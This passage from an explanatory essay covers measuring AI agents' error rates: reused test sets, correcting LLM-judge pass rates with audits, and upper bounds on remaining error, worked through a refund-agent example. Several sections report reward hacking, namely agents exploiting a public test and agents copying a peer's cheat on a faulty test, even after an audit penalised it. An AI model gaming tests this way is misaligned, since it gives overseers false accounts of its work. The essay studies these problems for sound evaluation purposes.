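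Businesses do reuse tests this heavily. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) analysed 574 past runs of one benchmark for a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. A full run has about 520 questions. Even if all 574 runs had tested systems fixed in advance, the margin of error covering all of them at once would be 9.8 points. In the study, 200 well-chosen questions reproduced the full score to within 1.03 points on average. Running fewer questions saves money, but it doesn't show whether the full score still matches the agent's performance on new questions.

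### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Two algorithms from 2015 make a test set last longer by limiting what developers learn from it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. It stands between the developer and the held-out cases:

1. The developer submits a version, and the program computes its average score on open development cases and on the held-out cases.
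2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the program returns only the development score. It adds random noise to the threshold, so that the developer can't work out the exact held-out score.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with some noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

A developer who doesn't overfit therefore learns almost nothing about the held-out cases and can keep using them. Dwork and colleagues tested this on data whose labels were coin flips, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They used the same 10,000 held-out examples to choose promising variables and then to score the finished classifier. With 500 variables, an ordinary holdout gave an accuracy of over 63%. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting and gave a score within its 4-point tolerance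 of the true accuracy.

The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for contests, tracks the best score so far. It releases a new score only if a submission beats the best by more than a set step, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a step of 1 point and a best score of 90%, a version that scores 90.4% gets "90%", and one that scores 91.6% gets "92%" after rounding. The best score can rise only so many times, which limits the number of paths a developer can take. Another version sets the step automatically, using a statistical test of whether the improvement is larger than expected by chance.

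Under the random-guessing attack with 4,000 labels, ordinary scoring became badly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance. Blum and Hardt also re-scored 1,785 real submissions to a contest and got almost the same ranking as the organisers. That contest had little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder barely changes a ranking that was already sound, but not that the contest needed it. The protection weakens if one participant has many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A retailer that gave each of ten engineers a separate Ladder on the same cases would lose much of the benefit.

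With 1,000 cases, neither algorithm offers a useful guarantee. For 200 submissions, Blum and Hardt's formula gives a margin of more than 30 points. The constants in Dwork and colleagues' proof would require about 6 million held-out cases for a 5-point margin, even with a budget of one. Both algorithms worked in experiments with far less data, but a 4-point tolerance is still large when the agent's error rate is 10%. Unlike most contest organisers, the retailer can also test on new requests, which arrive every day, and the main expense would be labelling them.

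### What repeated use did to ImageNet and Kaggle

By the late 2010s, researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same ImageNet photographs for almost a decade. When Recht and colleagues tested those classifiers on new photographs, the ranking barely changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If the classifiers had overfitted to the old test, the later ones, which had the most chance to adapt to it, should have lost the most on the new photographs.

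Roelofs and colleagues studied 120 contests on Kaggle, where participants submit predictions and see a public score based on part of the test data. They see their final score, based on the rest, only when the contest ends. The most popular of the contests studied in detail had over 35,000 submissions. Even among the top submissions, the public score was typically less than 1 point above the final score. The few contests with large gaps had very small test sets or data that wasn't split at random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting.

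Newer experiments had similar results. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 image and language models and compared choosing their settings on the test set with choosing them on separate data. Choosing on the test set raised scores on all five benchmarks, but often by less than other sources of noise did, and the ranking of models hardly changed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no such overfitting in about 60% of searches for the best settings. But the retailer wants to know the error rate as well as which agent is best, and a reused test can preserve the ranking while making every agent look slightly too good.

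One explanation for the small effects is that competing models make similar mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. On average, both were right or both were wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Chance tends to raise or lower the scores of similar models together, so one model can gain less over the others by luck. In the example of 200 equally good prompts, a correlation of 0.75 between their errors would halve the winner's gain from chance, from 2.6 points to 1.3. Another explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that developers who only check whether a new version clearly beats the old one are in effect using the Ladder.

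### Why agents may wear out a test faster

The Kaggle and ImageNet studies used new test cases but kept the same kind of scoring, so they provide no evidence about verifier overlap, which new cases alone can't reveal.

The retailer's test is also much smaller than ImageNet's, which has 50,000 images. Mania and colleagues calculate that this is enough to keep the scores of about 257,000 models within 1 point of their true values, if the models are fixed in advance.

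Agents and their developers also often get much more feedback than Kaggle participants, who see one number per submission. A coding agent may see which tests failed and why. A report that lists pass or fail for each of 1,000 cases has 2^1000 possible forms, so the path-counting argument gives no useful guarantee after a single round.

Prasad and colleagues included a task with coin flips as labels, so an honest agent could do no better than 50% on new data. The judges found reward hacking in 16.3% of runs on this task. In those runs, the median accuracy was 25 points higher on the public test than on the hidden one. Repeated scoring isn't the only possible cause, because the agents could also read the public labels, although they were told to use them only through the scoring program. Still, the gap is far larger than is typical on Kaggle. SpecBench also found large gaps between visible and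 hidden tests, although these are partly because the hidden tests are harder.

Optimising an agent automatically doesn't always cause overfitting. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026) describes a process that repeatedly rewrote agents to improve their scores. In all four series of agents checked on held-out problems, the scores rose at every step. In one series, for data-science code, they went from 69.4% to 84.4% on 900 problems with hidden tests. The improvements were clearly real, but scores on the development problems could have risen faster, widening the gap between the two.

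### Private, dated and replaced tests

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping a private test set, adding new examples regularly and reporting the training data's cutoff date. Developers and evaluators now do some of this. LiveCodeBench dates its coding problems, so an evaluator can use only those published after a model's training ended. NIST's evaluation programme relies on data that developers can't access. AI companies also report results on their own private tests. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 73.1% on an internal benchmark, Expert-SWE. OpenAI disclosed nothing about how it built or vetted the benchmark.

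Each kind of test has its own weakness. Dated problems may get harder or easier over time, so two models with different cutoffs can be compared only if the evaluator runs both on the same recent problems. A replacement test may not be better than the original, as OpenAI found with SWE-Bench Pro. A private test protects against leaks but prevents outsiders from finding its faults. Ganhotra argues that every published score, including one from a private benchmark, should come with an audit trail that covers the results of manual review, the unstated requirements in the tests, the checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

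Public transcripts have helped people check how benchmark results were produced. The SWE-bench project posts transcripts of submitted runs. After someone discovered that agents could find solutions in a repository's version history, outsiders used those transcripts to check how much this had affected the leaderboard. CAISI learned from other evaluators' posted transcripts that they had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while its own agents had been online.

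CAISI therefore encourages evaluators to share transcripts. If publishing all of them would give away the test, it suggests sharing those for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest held out. If even that is impossible, for example because of commercial secrecy, evaluators can describe how they configured the runs and checked them for cheating. A subset is much better evidence than a description because it gives outsiders verdicts to check. If they choose 100 of 1,000 cases at random and find 8 wrong verdicts, they can estimate that about 8% of the other 900 are wrong too. However, the 100 shared cases can no longer serve as a secret test.

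A test needs to stay secret only while it is in use. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, advises keeping several test sets and, after each round, demoting the old one to a validation set, which developers may use for tuning. The retailer could use July's requests to test its August release, then remove customers' personal details and give the requests and transcripts to its engineers and the vendor. August's requests would become the next test. The retailer should also run the previous agent on them so that it doesn't mistake a month of harder requests for a worse agent.

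## Correcting a pass rate with audited cases

The trained refund agent has a pass rate of 94.2% and a true error rate of 10%, but the retailer sees only the pass rate. To estimate the error rate, the retailer needs audit labels. It can use them to count the agent's mistakes directly, or to measure the grader's error rates and use those to correct the pass rate. The retailer can reuse old labels for the correction, but the corrected estimate is sometimes less accurate than the uncorrected one.

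### Auditing passes and fails separately

The direct method is to draw one random sample from the accepted refunds and another from the rejected ones, and have a person check both. If a is the share of audited passes that are wrong, and b is the share of audited fails that are wrong, then

e = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Of the trained agent's 1,000 refunds, 942 passed and 58 failed. The agent made mistakes in 60 of the passes and 40 of the fails. Suppose auditors check 157 passes and find 10 mistakes, then check 29 fails and find 20. The mistake rates are 6.4% and 69.0%. Weighting each rate by its group's share of all refunds gives an estimate of 0.942 × 0.064 + 0.058 × 0.690, or 10%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 30 mistakes in 186 cases, or 16%, because the auditors checked half of the fails but only a sixth of the passes.

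If the pass rate itself is known precisely, the variance of the estimate is

p² × a(1 − a) / (passes audited) + (1 − p)² × b(1 − b) / (fails audited)

This gives a 95% margin of 3.7 points. The passes account for 93% of the variance because each mistake the auditors find among them represents six mistakes. Extra labels should therefore go mostly to passes, even though about 15 of every 16 refunds checked there turn out to be fine.

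Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that no standard estimator is more precise than this kind of weighting in large samples, unless it relies on further assumptions about the grader. The result holds when the labelled cases are a random sample and the grader gives only a pass or a fail.

### What a review of failures misses

Reviewing only the cases the grader rejected can lower the error estimate but never raise it, because the review misses any mistakes the grader passed. Suppose the retailer reviews all 58 of the trained agent's fails and finds 40 mistakes and 18 refunds that the grader should have passed. It then lowers its error estimate from 5.8% to 4.0%. The same review before training would have given 9.0%, so the retailer would conclude that training had cut the error rate by more than half, even though the true rate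 hadn't changed.

Adding complaints helps only a little, because customers rarely complain about mistakes in their favour. If 20 customers complain about accepted refunds and 5 of them are right, the estimate rises to 4.5%.

Chen and colleagues' proof requires that the choice of which cases to label be independent of both the verdict and the truth. Auditors can relax this requirement if they know each case's chance of selection and weight its label by the inverse of that chance. The retailer could therefore check every complaint and count the passes that drew no complaint as a separate group. It would still have to audit a random sample of that group, because weighting can't correct for a group with no labels.

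### Working back from the grader's error rates

The other method starts from the identity p = (1 − e)s + ef, where s is the share of right results that the grader accepts and f is the share of wrong ones. Collecting the terms in 1 − e gives p = f + (1 − e)(s − f), so

true success = 1 − e = (p − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI judges.

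Suppose the retailer measured its grader before training and found s = 98% and f = 10%. For the agent of that time, the correction gives (0.892 − 0.10) / 0.88 = 90%, which is right. For the trained agent, it gives (0.942 − 0.10) / 0.88 = 95.7%, an error rate of 4.3%. The uncorrected error rate was 5.8%, so the correction moves the estimate further from the true 10%. The old f no longer applies because most of the trained agent's remaining mistakes are kinds the grader misses. With the current f of 60%, the correction gives (0.942 − 0.60) / 0.38 = 90%, an error rate of 10%.

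If s hasn't changed, using an old value of Youden's J (s − f) gives an estimated error rate equal to the true rate times the ratio of the current J to the old J. Here that ratio is 0.38 / 0.88, or about 0.43.

Even a current f comes with uncertainty, because the retailer has to estimate it from a few audited mistakes. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − e)² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + e² × f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f)²

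where n is the number of cases graded, m₁ the number of audited right results and m₀ the number of audited wrong ones. Their 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. It also adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count and shifts the centre slightly, which makes it more reliable in small samples. In simulations with 200 labels and a judge with s = 90% and f = 30%, the interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while an interval around the raw pass rate nearly always missed it.

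The interval can be very wide when J is small. Suppose auditors check a random 200 of the trained agent's refunds and find 20 wrong and 180 right. The grader had passed 12 of the wrong refunds and 176 of the right ones. Combining these counts with the pass rate on another 1,000 refunds gives an interval of 0.8% to 17.3% for the true error rate. The retailer would do better to ignore the grader and estimate the error rate from the audit alone. With 20 of the 200 audited refunds wrong, this gives an interval of about 6.6% to 14.9%.

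Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise than using the labels alone. If an agent has a 10% error rate and the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong results, that accuracy must exceed about 93%, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of cases. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

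They also propose choosing how many right and wrong results to label, since the two contribute unequally to the variance. For the trained refund agent, the best ratio would be roughly one wrong result to three right ones, but a random audit finds one wrong result to nine right ones. The retailer could add wrong results by planting mistakes, but it would then measure how well the grader catches planted mistakes instead of the agent's own.

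*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same correction to test whether an error rate is below a set limit. If the limit is 15% and the trained agent is exactly at it, the grader should reject 7.7% of cases. It rejects 5.8%. If the retailer knew s and f exactly, a rejection rate under 6.3% on 1,000 verdicts would be enough to conclude, at the 5% significance level, that the agent is below the limit. With s and f estimated from the 200 audited refunds, the rejection rate has to be under 4.5%, so the agent fails the test. Feng and colleagues call this difference in statistical power the "oracle gap", and none of the practical methods they compared closed it.

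### Adjusting an audit with the grader's verdicts

Prediction-powered inference starts from the audit and uses the grader only to adjust it. A random audit may happen to contain more mistakes than usual, and the grader's verdicts on the same cases can give a hint of this. The version called PPI++ estimates the error rate as

(share of audited cases that are wrong) + λ × (grader's failure rate on all cases − its failure rate on the audited cases)

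Suppose auditors check 200 refunds and find 23 wrong, or 11.5%. The grader failed 7.0% of those 200 but 5.8% of all refunds, so the sample was probably a bit worse than average. With λ = 0.63, the estimated error rate falls to 11.5 − 0.63 × 1.2, or 10.7%.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original method, which in effect always uses λ = 1. It gives valid intervals without any assumption about the model that supplies the predictions, but bad predictions can make those intervals wider than intervals based on the labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixed this by choosing λ from the data. If the grader is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the audited cases.

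When graded cases far outnumber labels, the best λ is the share of wrong results among fails minus the share among passes. For the trained agent, that is 69.0% − 6.4%, which gives the 0.63. PPI++ therefore uses the same information as the direct audit, and Chen and colleagues show that the two are equivalent in large samples when verdicts are pass or fail. PPI++ can also handle a judge that gives scores.

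PPI++ has the largest advantage over the Rogan-Gladen correction when the judge is poor. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with a J of 0.2, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. They also tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, using only 10% of the votes (fewer than 50 per comparison) as labels. The 90% intervals for one model's win rate averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen.

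### Which old labels can be reused

PPI++ and the direct audit assume that the labelled cases come from the same stream as the rest. Rogan-Gladen assumes only that s and f are the same for the labelled cases and the rest. Lee and colleagues prefer it because it still works when the agent gets more or fewer cases right, as long as the judge treats right and wrong results as before.

The table shows two changes since the retailer's original audit. In one, the untrained agent faces a month of harder requests and gets 30% of them wrong, with s and f unchanged. In the other, the retailer has trained the agent against the grader.

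| Estimate of the error rate | Harder requests | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 28.4% | 5.8% |
| Rogan-Gladen with the old s and f | 30.0% | 4.3% |
| Direct audit or PPI++ with the old labels | 24.5% | 5.9% |
| Either method with new labels | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| True error rate | 30% | 10% |

Rogan-Gladen with old labels is exactly right for the harder month and least accurate for the trained agent. The first column is a favourable case because, in practice, harder requests may also lead to different kinds of mistakes, which would change f.

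Lee and colleagues suggest measuring s and f separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group's pass rate and then combining the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also includes a version of its method for judges whose accuracy varies between kinds of output. Grouping would show the retailer which refunds its grader can't judge, but wouldn't solve the problem. When a replacement is still on order, the grader passes nearly every refund, right or wrong. J is close to zero in that group, so no correction can recover the error rate from the grader's verdicts.

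### Two models, one set of labels

Reusing labels is especially attractive when a business compares its current model with a new one. It already has labels for the current model, so it measures the judge's s and f on those labels and applies the same values to both models. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, where the answer key gives each model's true accuracy. The judge saw a model's reasoning without its final answer and had to decide whether the reasoning led to the correct answer.

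Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B. On the biology questions, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, so Gemma was ahead by 4.8 points. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were:

| Method | Estimate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels for Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels for both models | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
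| PPI++, labels for both models | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the shared labels turned Gemma's 5-point lead into a 33-point deficit, with an interval far from the true value. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Because the correction used the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers, it treated Gemma's rejected right answers as wrong answers. It then divided the gap by the J for Qwen, 0.38, which made the gap 2.6 times as large. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the estimate was −21.8 points, which also had the wrong sign.

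Fiedler derives a formula for this bias that also covers the refund agent. If Δs and Δf are the true rates minus the borrowed ones, the corrected success rate is too high by

[(1 − e)Δs + eΔf] / (borrowed J)

For the trained refund agent, Δs is 0 and Δf is 0.50, so the bias is 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.88, or 5.7 percentage points, which is the difference between 4.3% and 10%.

Switching to PPI++ doesn't help if the labels still come from only one model. Fiedler shows that λ must then equal 1/J for the estimate to be unbiased, which makes PPI++ the same as the Rogan-Gladen correction. The PPI++ result in the table used the same total number of labels as the shared version, but split them between the two models. It correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated the lead, and its interval also missed the true value.

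Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals, as a warning sign. In biology, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. But an interval that includes zero doesn't guarantee that shared labels are safe to use. On the mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero and the two models were practically tied, yet the shared labels still put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other. The intervals for both gaps excluded a tie. A business also needs labels for both models to measure J for each, which removes much of the saving from sharing labels.

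### How many labels a judge can save

Even with fresh labels and the best estimator, there is a limit to how much a judge can help. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge can make each label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, ρ² is at most one half. The judge then can't cut the number of labels needed by more than half, even if it grades an unlimited number of cases.

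Suppose an agent gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a judge catches all 100 but also rejects 100 correct results. The judge and the agent are each right in 90% of cases, but only half of the judge's rejections are real mistakes. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true results (ρ²) is 0.44, so each audited label improves the estimate as much as about 1.8 labels would without the judge.

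The theorem applies only if the verdicts and the truth are both pass or fail, auditors choose cases uniformly at random, and the estimate is unbiased whatever the judge's error rates are. The share of verdicts that are correct must also be at least 50% and no higher than the agent's success rate. If the judge makes fewer mistakes than the agent, the limit is looser. A judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes could in principle make each label worth eight without the judge. Using s and f from another agent can appear to beat the limit, but only by assuming that the judge's error rates are the same for both agents.

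The refund grader is more accurate than the agent, so the factor-of-two limit doesn't apply to it. Before training, the grader was 97.2% accurate, and its verdicts made each audited label worth 3.6 labels used without the grader. After training, it is still 92.2% accurate, but each audited label is worth only 1.3.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on a general-knowledge test, judges doubled the value of a label only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. When judges gave scores instead of verdicts, the value of a label slightly more than doubled for one stronger model. Larger savings are most likely on tasks that are much easier to check than to do. The limit also applies to human raters, so cheap raters who are less accurate than the agent can't replace expert auditors.

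### Whose work to label, how much and how often

The retailer should label the work of the agent it is reporting on, using the same version and number of retries that customers get. If it is comparing two agents, it needs labels for both, preferably on the same requests. Auditors need the order, delivery and payment records as well as the conversation, but they shouldn't see the grader's verdict because it could influence theirs.

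The retailer can roughly estimate a and b from a pilot of about 100 passes and 20 fails, then use the variance formula to calculate how many labels it needs. For the trained agent, it needs about 630 labels for a margin of 2 points and about 2,500 for a margin of 1 point, with nine-tenths of them from passes. Before training, about 170 labels would have been enough for the 2-point margin. If the audited passes contain no mistakes, the formula wrongly sets their error rate to zero, and the retailer needs an upper limit on that rate instead.

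New labels are necessary after any change to the agent, the grader or the refund policy. Between such changes, a small check can show whether the old labels still apply. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose labelling a few cases for each new system or period and testing whether the old calibration is still right on average. If it isn't, the business must recalibrate or stop reporting an absolute pass rate. They tried this on five versions of a chatbot, with GPT-5 standing in for the expert. The calibration from one version passed the test on three others but failed on the fifth, a deliberately unhelpful version whose GPT-5 scores averaged 0.31 lower than predicted.

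The original audit found that 1.1% of passes were wrong, so the retailer could check 100 new passes and relabel if it finds four or more mistakes. It would find that many about 3% of the time if the error rate were still 1.1%, and 89% of the time with the trained agent.

### When auditors disagree

All these methods treat the audit label as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that auditors agree or resolve their differences by a rule fixed in advance, and they note that when people systematically disagree, the quantity to estimate may be a distribution of opinions instead of a single error rate. In refund cases, many disagreements between auditors come from gaps in the policy. The retailer should settle those by rewriting the policy and then apply the new wording to every audited case, including those on which the auditors agreed.

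For the remaining disputes, two auditors can label each case independently, and the retailer can calculate the error rate twice, counting every disputed refund first as right and then as wrong. Suppose the auditors agree that the refund was wrong in 7 of the 157 audited passes and disagree on 6 more. Among the 29 fails, they agree that the refund was wrong in 18 and disagree on 3. The two error rates are 7.8% and 12.0%. The retailer should report that range as well as the sampling margin, since auditing more cases of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range.

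Auditors also make plain mistakes, and these matter most among the cases the grader passed. An auditor who wrongly rejects 5% of correct refunds would add about 7 false alarms to the 10 real mistakes in the sample of 157. Rechecking every refund the auditor marked wrong would remove most of the false alarms. But a random sample of the refunds marked right needs rechecking too, because otherwise the recheck can only lower the estimated error rate, just as reviewing only the cases the grader failed can.

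## What upper limit on remaining error the data can support

Before the retailer lets its agent issue refunds unsupervised, it may care more about the highest error rate consistent with the evidence than about the best estimate. A pass rate alone hardly limits how high the error rate could be. Random audits do limit it, but the limit depends on how many mistakes the auditors miss and whether mistakes come in clusters.

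### What the pass rate allows without audits

Suppose the retailer knows only that the trained agent passes 94.2% of cases. If the grader never rejects a right result, as Moya and colleagues assume in their model, then every rejected case is a mistake. The grader rejects a share 1 − f of all mistakes, so e(1 − f) = 1 − p, and

e = (1 − p) / (1 − f)

The answer depends heavily on f:

| False-pass rate (f) | Error rate if the grader accepts all right results | Error rate if it accepts 98% of them |
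|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| 30% | 8.3% | 5.6% |
| 60% | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 58% | 47.5% |

The refund grader accepts 98% of correct results and 60% of the trained agent's mistakes, so the true error rate of 10% is in the last column.

If the grader never rejects a right result, the error rate is at least 5.8%, but it could be as high as 100% because all 942 accepted results per 1,000 cases could be wrong. The training record can't narrow that range, since it would look the same whichever accepted results were wrong. If the grader rejects right results at an unknown rate, the 5.8% minimum no longer holds, because all 58 rejections per 1,000 cases could be mistakes.

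Uncertainty about f matters most when f is high. Raising f from 0% to 30% adds 2.5 points to the error rate in the middle column, while raising it from 60% to 90% adds 43.5 points. Training against the grader can push f into that higher range.

### What a clean audit supports

Now suppose the retailer switches to a much better agent, and auditors check 300 of its refunds at random without finding a mistake. If each refund has a chance e of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of a clean audit is (1 − e)^n, where n is the number of audited cases. The usual 95% upper limit is the error rate at which a clean audit would happen only 5% of the time:

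e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an audit of n independent, randomly sampled cases finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 300 cases, the limit is 0.99%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A limit of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 audited cases with no errors.

If the auditors find mistakes, the upper limit is the error rate at which they would find that many or fewer only 5% of the time.

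| Mistakes found | Upper limit from 300 audits | Audits needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |

The retailer has to choose the sample size in advance and count every audit. An audit of 300 cases has about a 5% chance of finding no errors in an agent with a 1% error rate. If the retailer audits ten such agents, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will have a clean audit and could be shipped. Choosing the best of many versions on one test set creates the same problem.

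The limit also applies only to the group that the auditors sampled. If they checked 300 passes but none of the fails, they can conclude that at most 1% of passes are wrong. If 94.2% of cases pass and we count every fail as a mistake, the overall error rate is at most 0.942 × 1% + 5.8%, or about 6.7%. Calculating this overall limit doesn't require knowing f.

### Mistakes that auditors miss

If the remaining error rate is e and auditors catch only 80% of mistakes, they will find mistakes in a share 0.8e of cases. An audit of 300 cases that finds no mistakes then limits 0.8e to 1%, so the upper limit on e is 1.25%.

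The retailer could measure the catch rate by planting mistakes among the audited cases. If auditors catch 40 of 50, the estimate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 68%, which would raise the limit to about 1.5%. Planted mistakes may also be easier to spot than the agent's own.

Another method uses two reviewers who check the same cases separately. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching and marking some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If the first reviewer finds A mistakes, the second finds B, and C of these are the same, then the first reviewer caught a share C/B of the second one's mistakes. If that share holds for all mistakes,

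total mistakes = A × B / C

Suppose the trained agent made 100 mistakes in 1,000 refunds. If two reviewers each catch 80% of the mistakes independently, each finds 80, and they have 64 in common. The estimated total is 80 × 80 / 64 = 100 mistakes. Together the reviewers have found 96, so they correctly conclude that 4 are still missing.

This estimate is too low if both reviewers miss the same kind of mistake. Suppose 50 of the 100 mistakes are refunds for which the agent didn't cancel a replacement, and neither reviewer looks at the shipping records. Of the other 50 mistakes, each reviewer finds 40, with 32 in common. The estimate is 40 × 40 / 32 = 50, half the true number. The reviewers have found 48 mistakes and think 2 remain, but 52 do.

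A milder version of this happens whenever some mistakes are harder to see than others. Let θ be the chance that a reviewer catches a particular mistake. If both reviewers work in the same way, the estimate is, on average in large samples,

true number × (average of θ)² / (average of θ²)

Variation in θ makes the two reviewers' results overlap more than independence predicts, as it does with Eckhardt and Lee's separately written programs, so the estimate is too low. But if one reviewer concentrates on payments and the other on policy, they will find few of the same mistakes, and the estimate may be too high.

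The method also needs a fair number of mistakes. If the reviewers find 6 and 5 mistakes with 3 in common, the estimated total is 10, but with 2 in common it would be 15. I'd use it mainly as a warning, since a large estimate of unseen mistakes is a good reason to look further, while a small one is weak evidence that few remain. The method is more informative if only one reviewer has the shipping and payment records, because the retailer can then see which mistakes only the records reveal.

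### Mistakes that come in clusters

The rule of three also assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the 300 audited refunds come from 30 customers with ten each, and mistakes on the same customer's refunds have a correlation of 0.2. The audit is then equivalent to 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 107, independent cases, and the limit rises from 1% to about 2.8%. If each customer's refunds were either all right or all wrong, the audit would be equivalent to only 30 independent cases, and the limit would be 9.5%.

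A clean audit finds no mistakes, so it can't be used to estimate how correlated mistakes are. The retailer has to take the correlation from an earlier audit or assume a value.

Sampling single refunds at random from a whole month avoids the problem for that month, because the sample represents the month's refunds even if the mistakes cluster. But even if a sample from March contains no mistakes, something that makes many refunds go wrong together could still happen in April.

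One way AI agents fail together is by copying each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade code that targeted specific test inputs and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network cheated in every round.

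On one problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. With warnings, the share in that later round was 12%.

On a second problem, the agents never cheated in 3,055 submissions. The rule of three puts the upper limit on their cheating rate for that problem at about 0.1%, but these submissions are very weak evidence about what the agents would do on another problem.

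All the agents in the networks used the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, and the faulty test gave them an unusually strong reason to cheat. Models also differ a lot. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. So the 44% and 2% can't be used to estimate how correlated mistakes are among agents handling refunds, but they show why a retailer whose agents read a common file of notes or past cases shouldn't treat those agents' mistakes as independent.

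Finding a mistake doesn't necessarily stop it from spreading. In another of Vaid's experiments, 96% of agents copied a cheat that the shared record listed as accepted. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% still copied it.

### Why testing can't establish very low error rates

Each tenfold reduction in the limit takes ten times as many clean audits. If an auditor needs five minutes per refund, the costs are:

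| Upper limit | Clean audits needed | Auditor time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 250,000 hours |

The work in the last row would take one person more than a century of full-time work. Few retailers need such a limit for ordinary refunds, but a business might want it for an action that could empty its bank account.

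Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, of NASA, considered a system required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or over a million years, before its first failure. Even a test of 10,000 copies at once would be expected to take 114 years to produce a failure.

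They also examined two ways around this. Reliability growth models extrapolate from failures engineers have already fixed. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six recorded bugs. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

The other way is multi-version programming, but at such low failure rates it is nearly impossible to check whether the versions fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, engineers could test for 100 years, probably never see two versions fail together, and still overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

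Running the tests faster helps only if someone can check the results equally fast. Butler and Finelli note that deciding whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it. For the refund agent, producing audit labels takes more work than simulating requests.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if an observer with no prior knowledge sees a program work for t hours without failure, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next t hours. Similarly, after 3,000 correct refunds, the chance that the next 3,000 will all be correct is about 50%.

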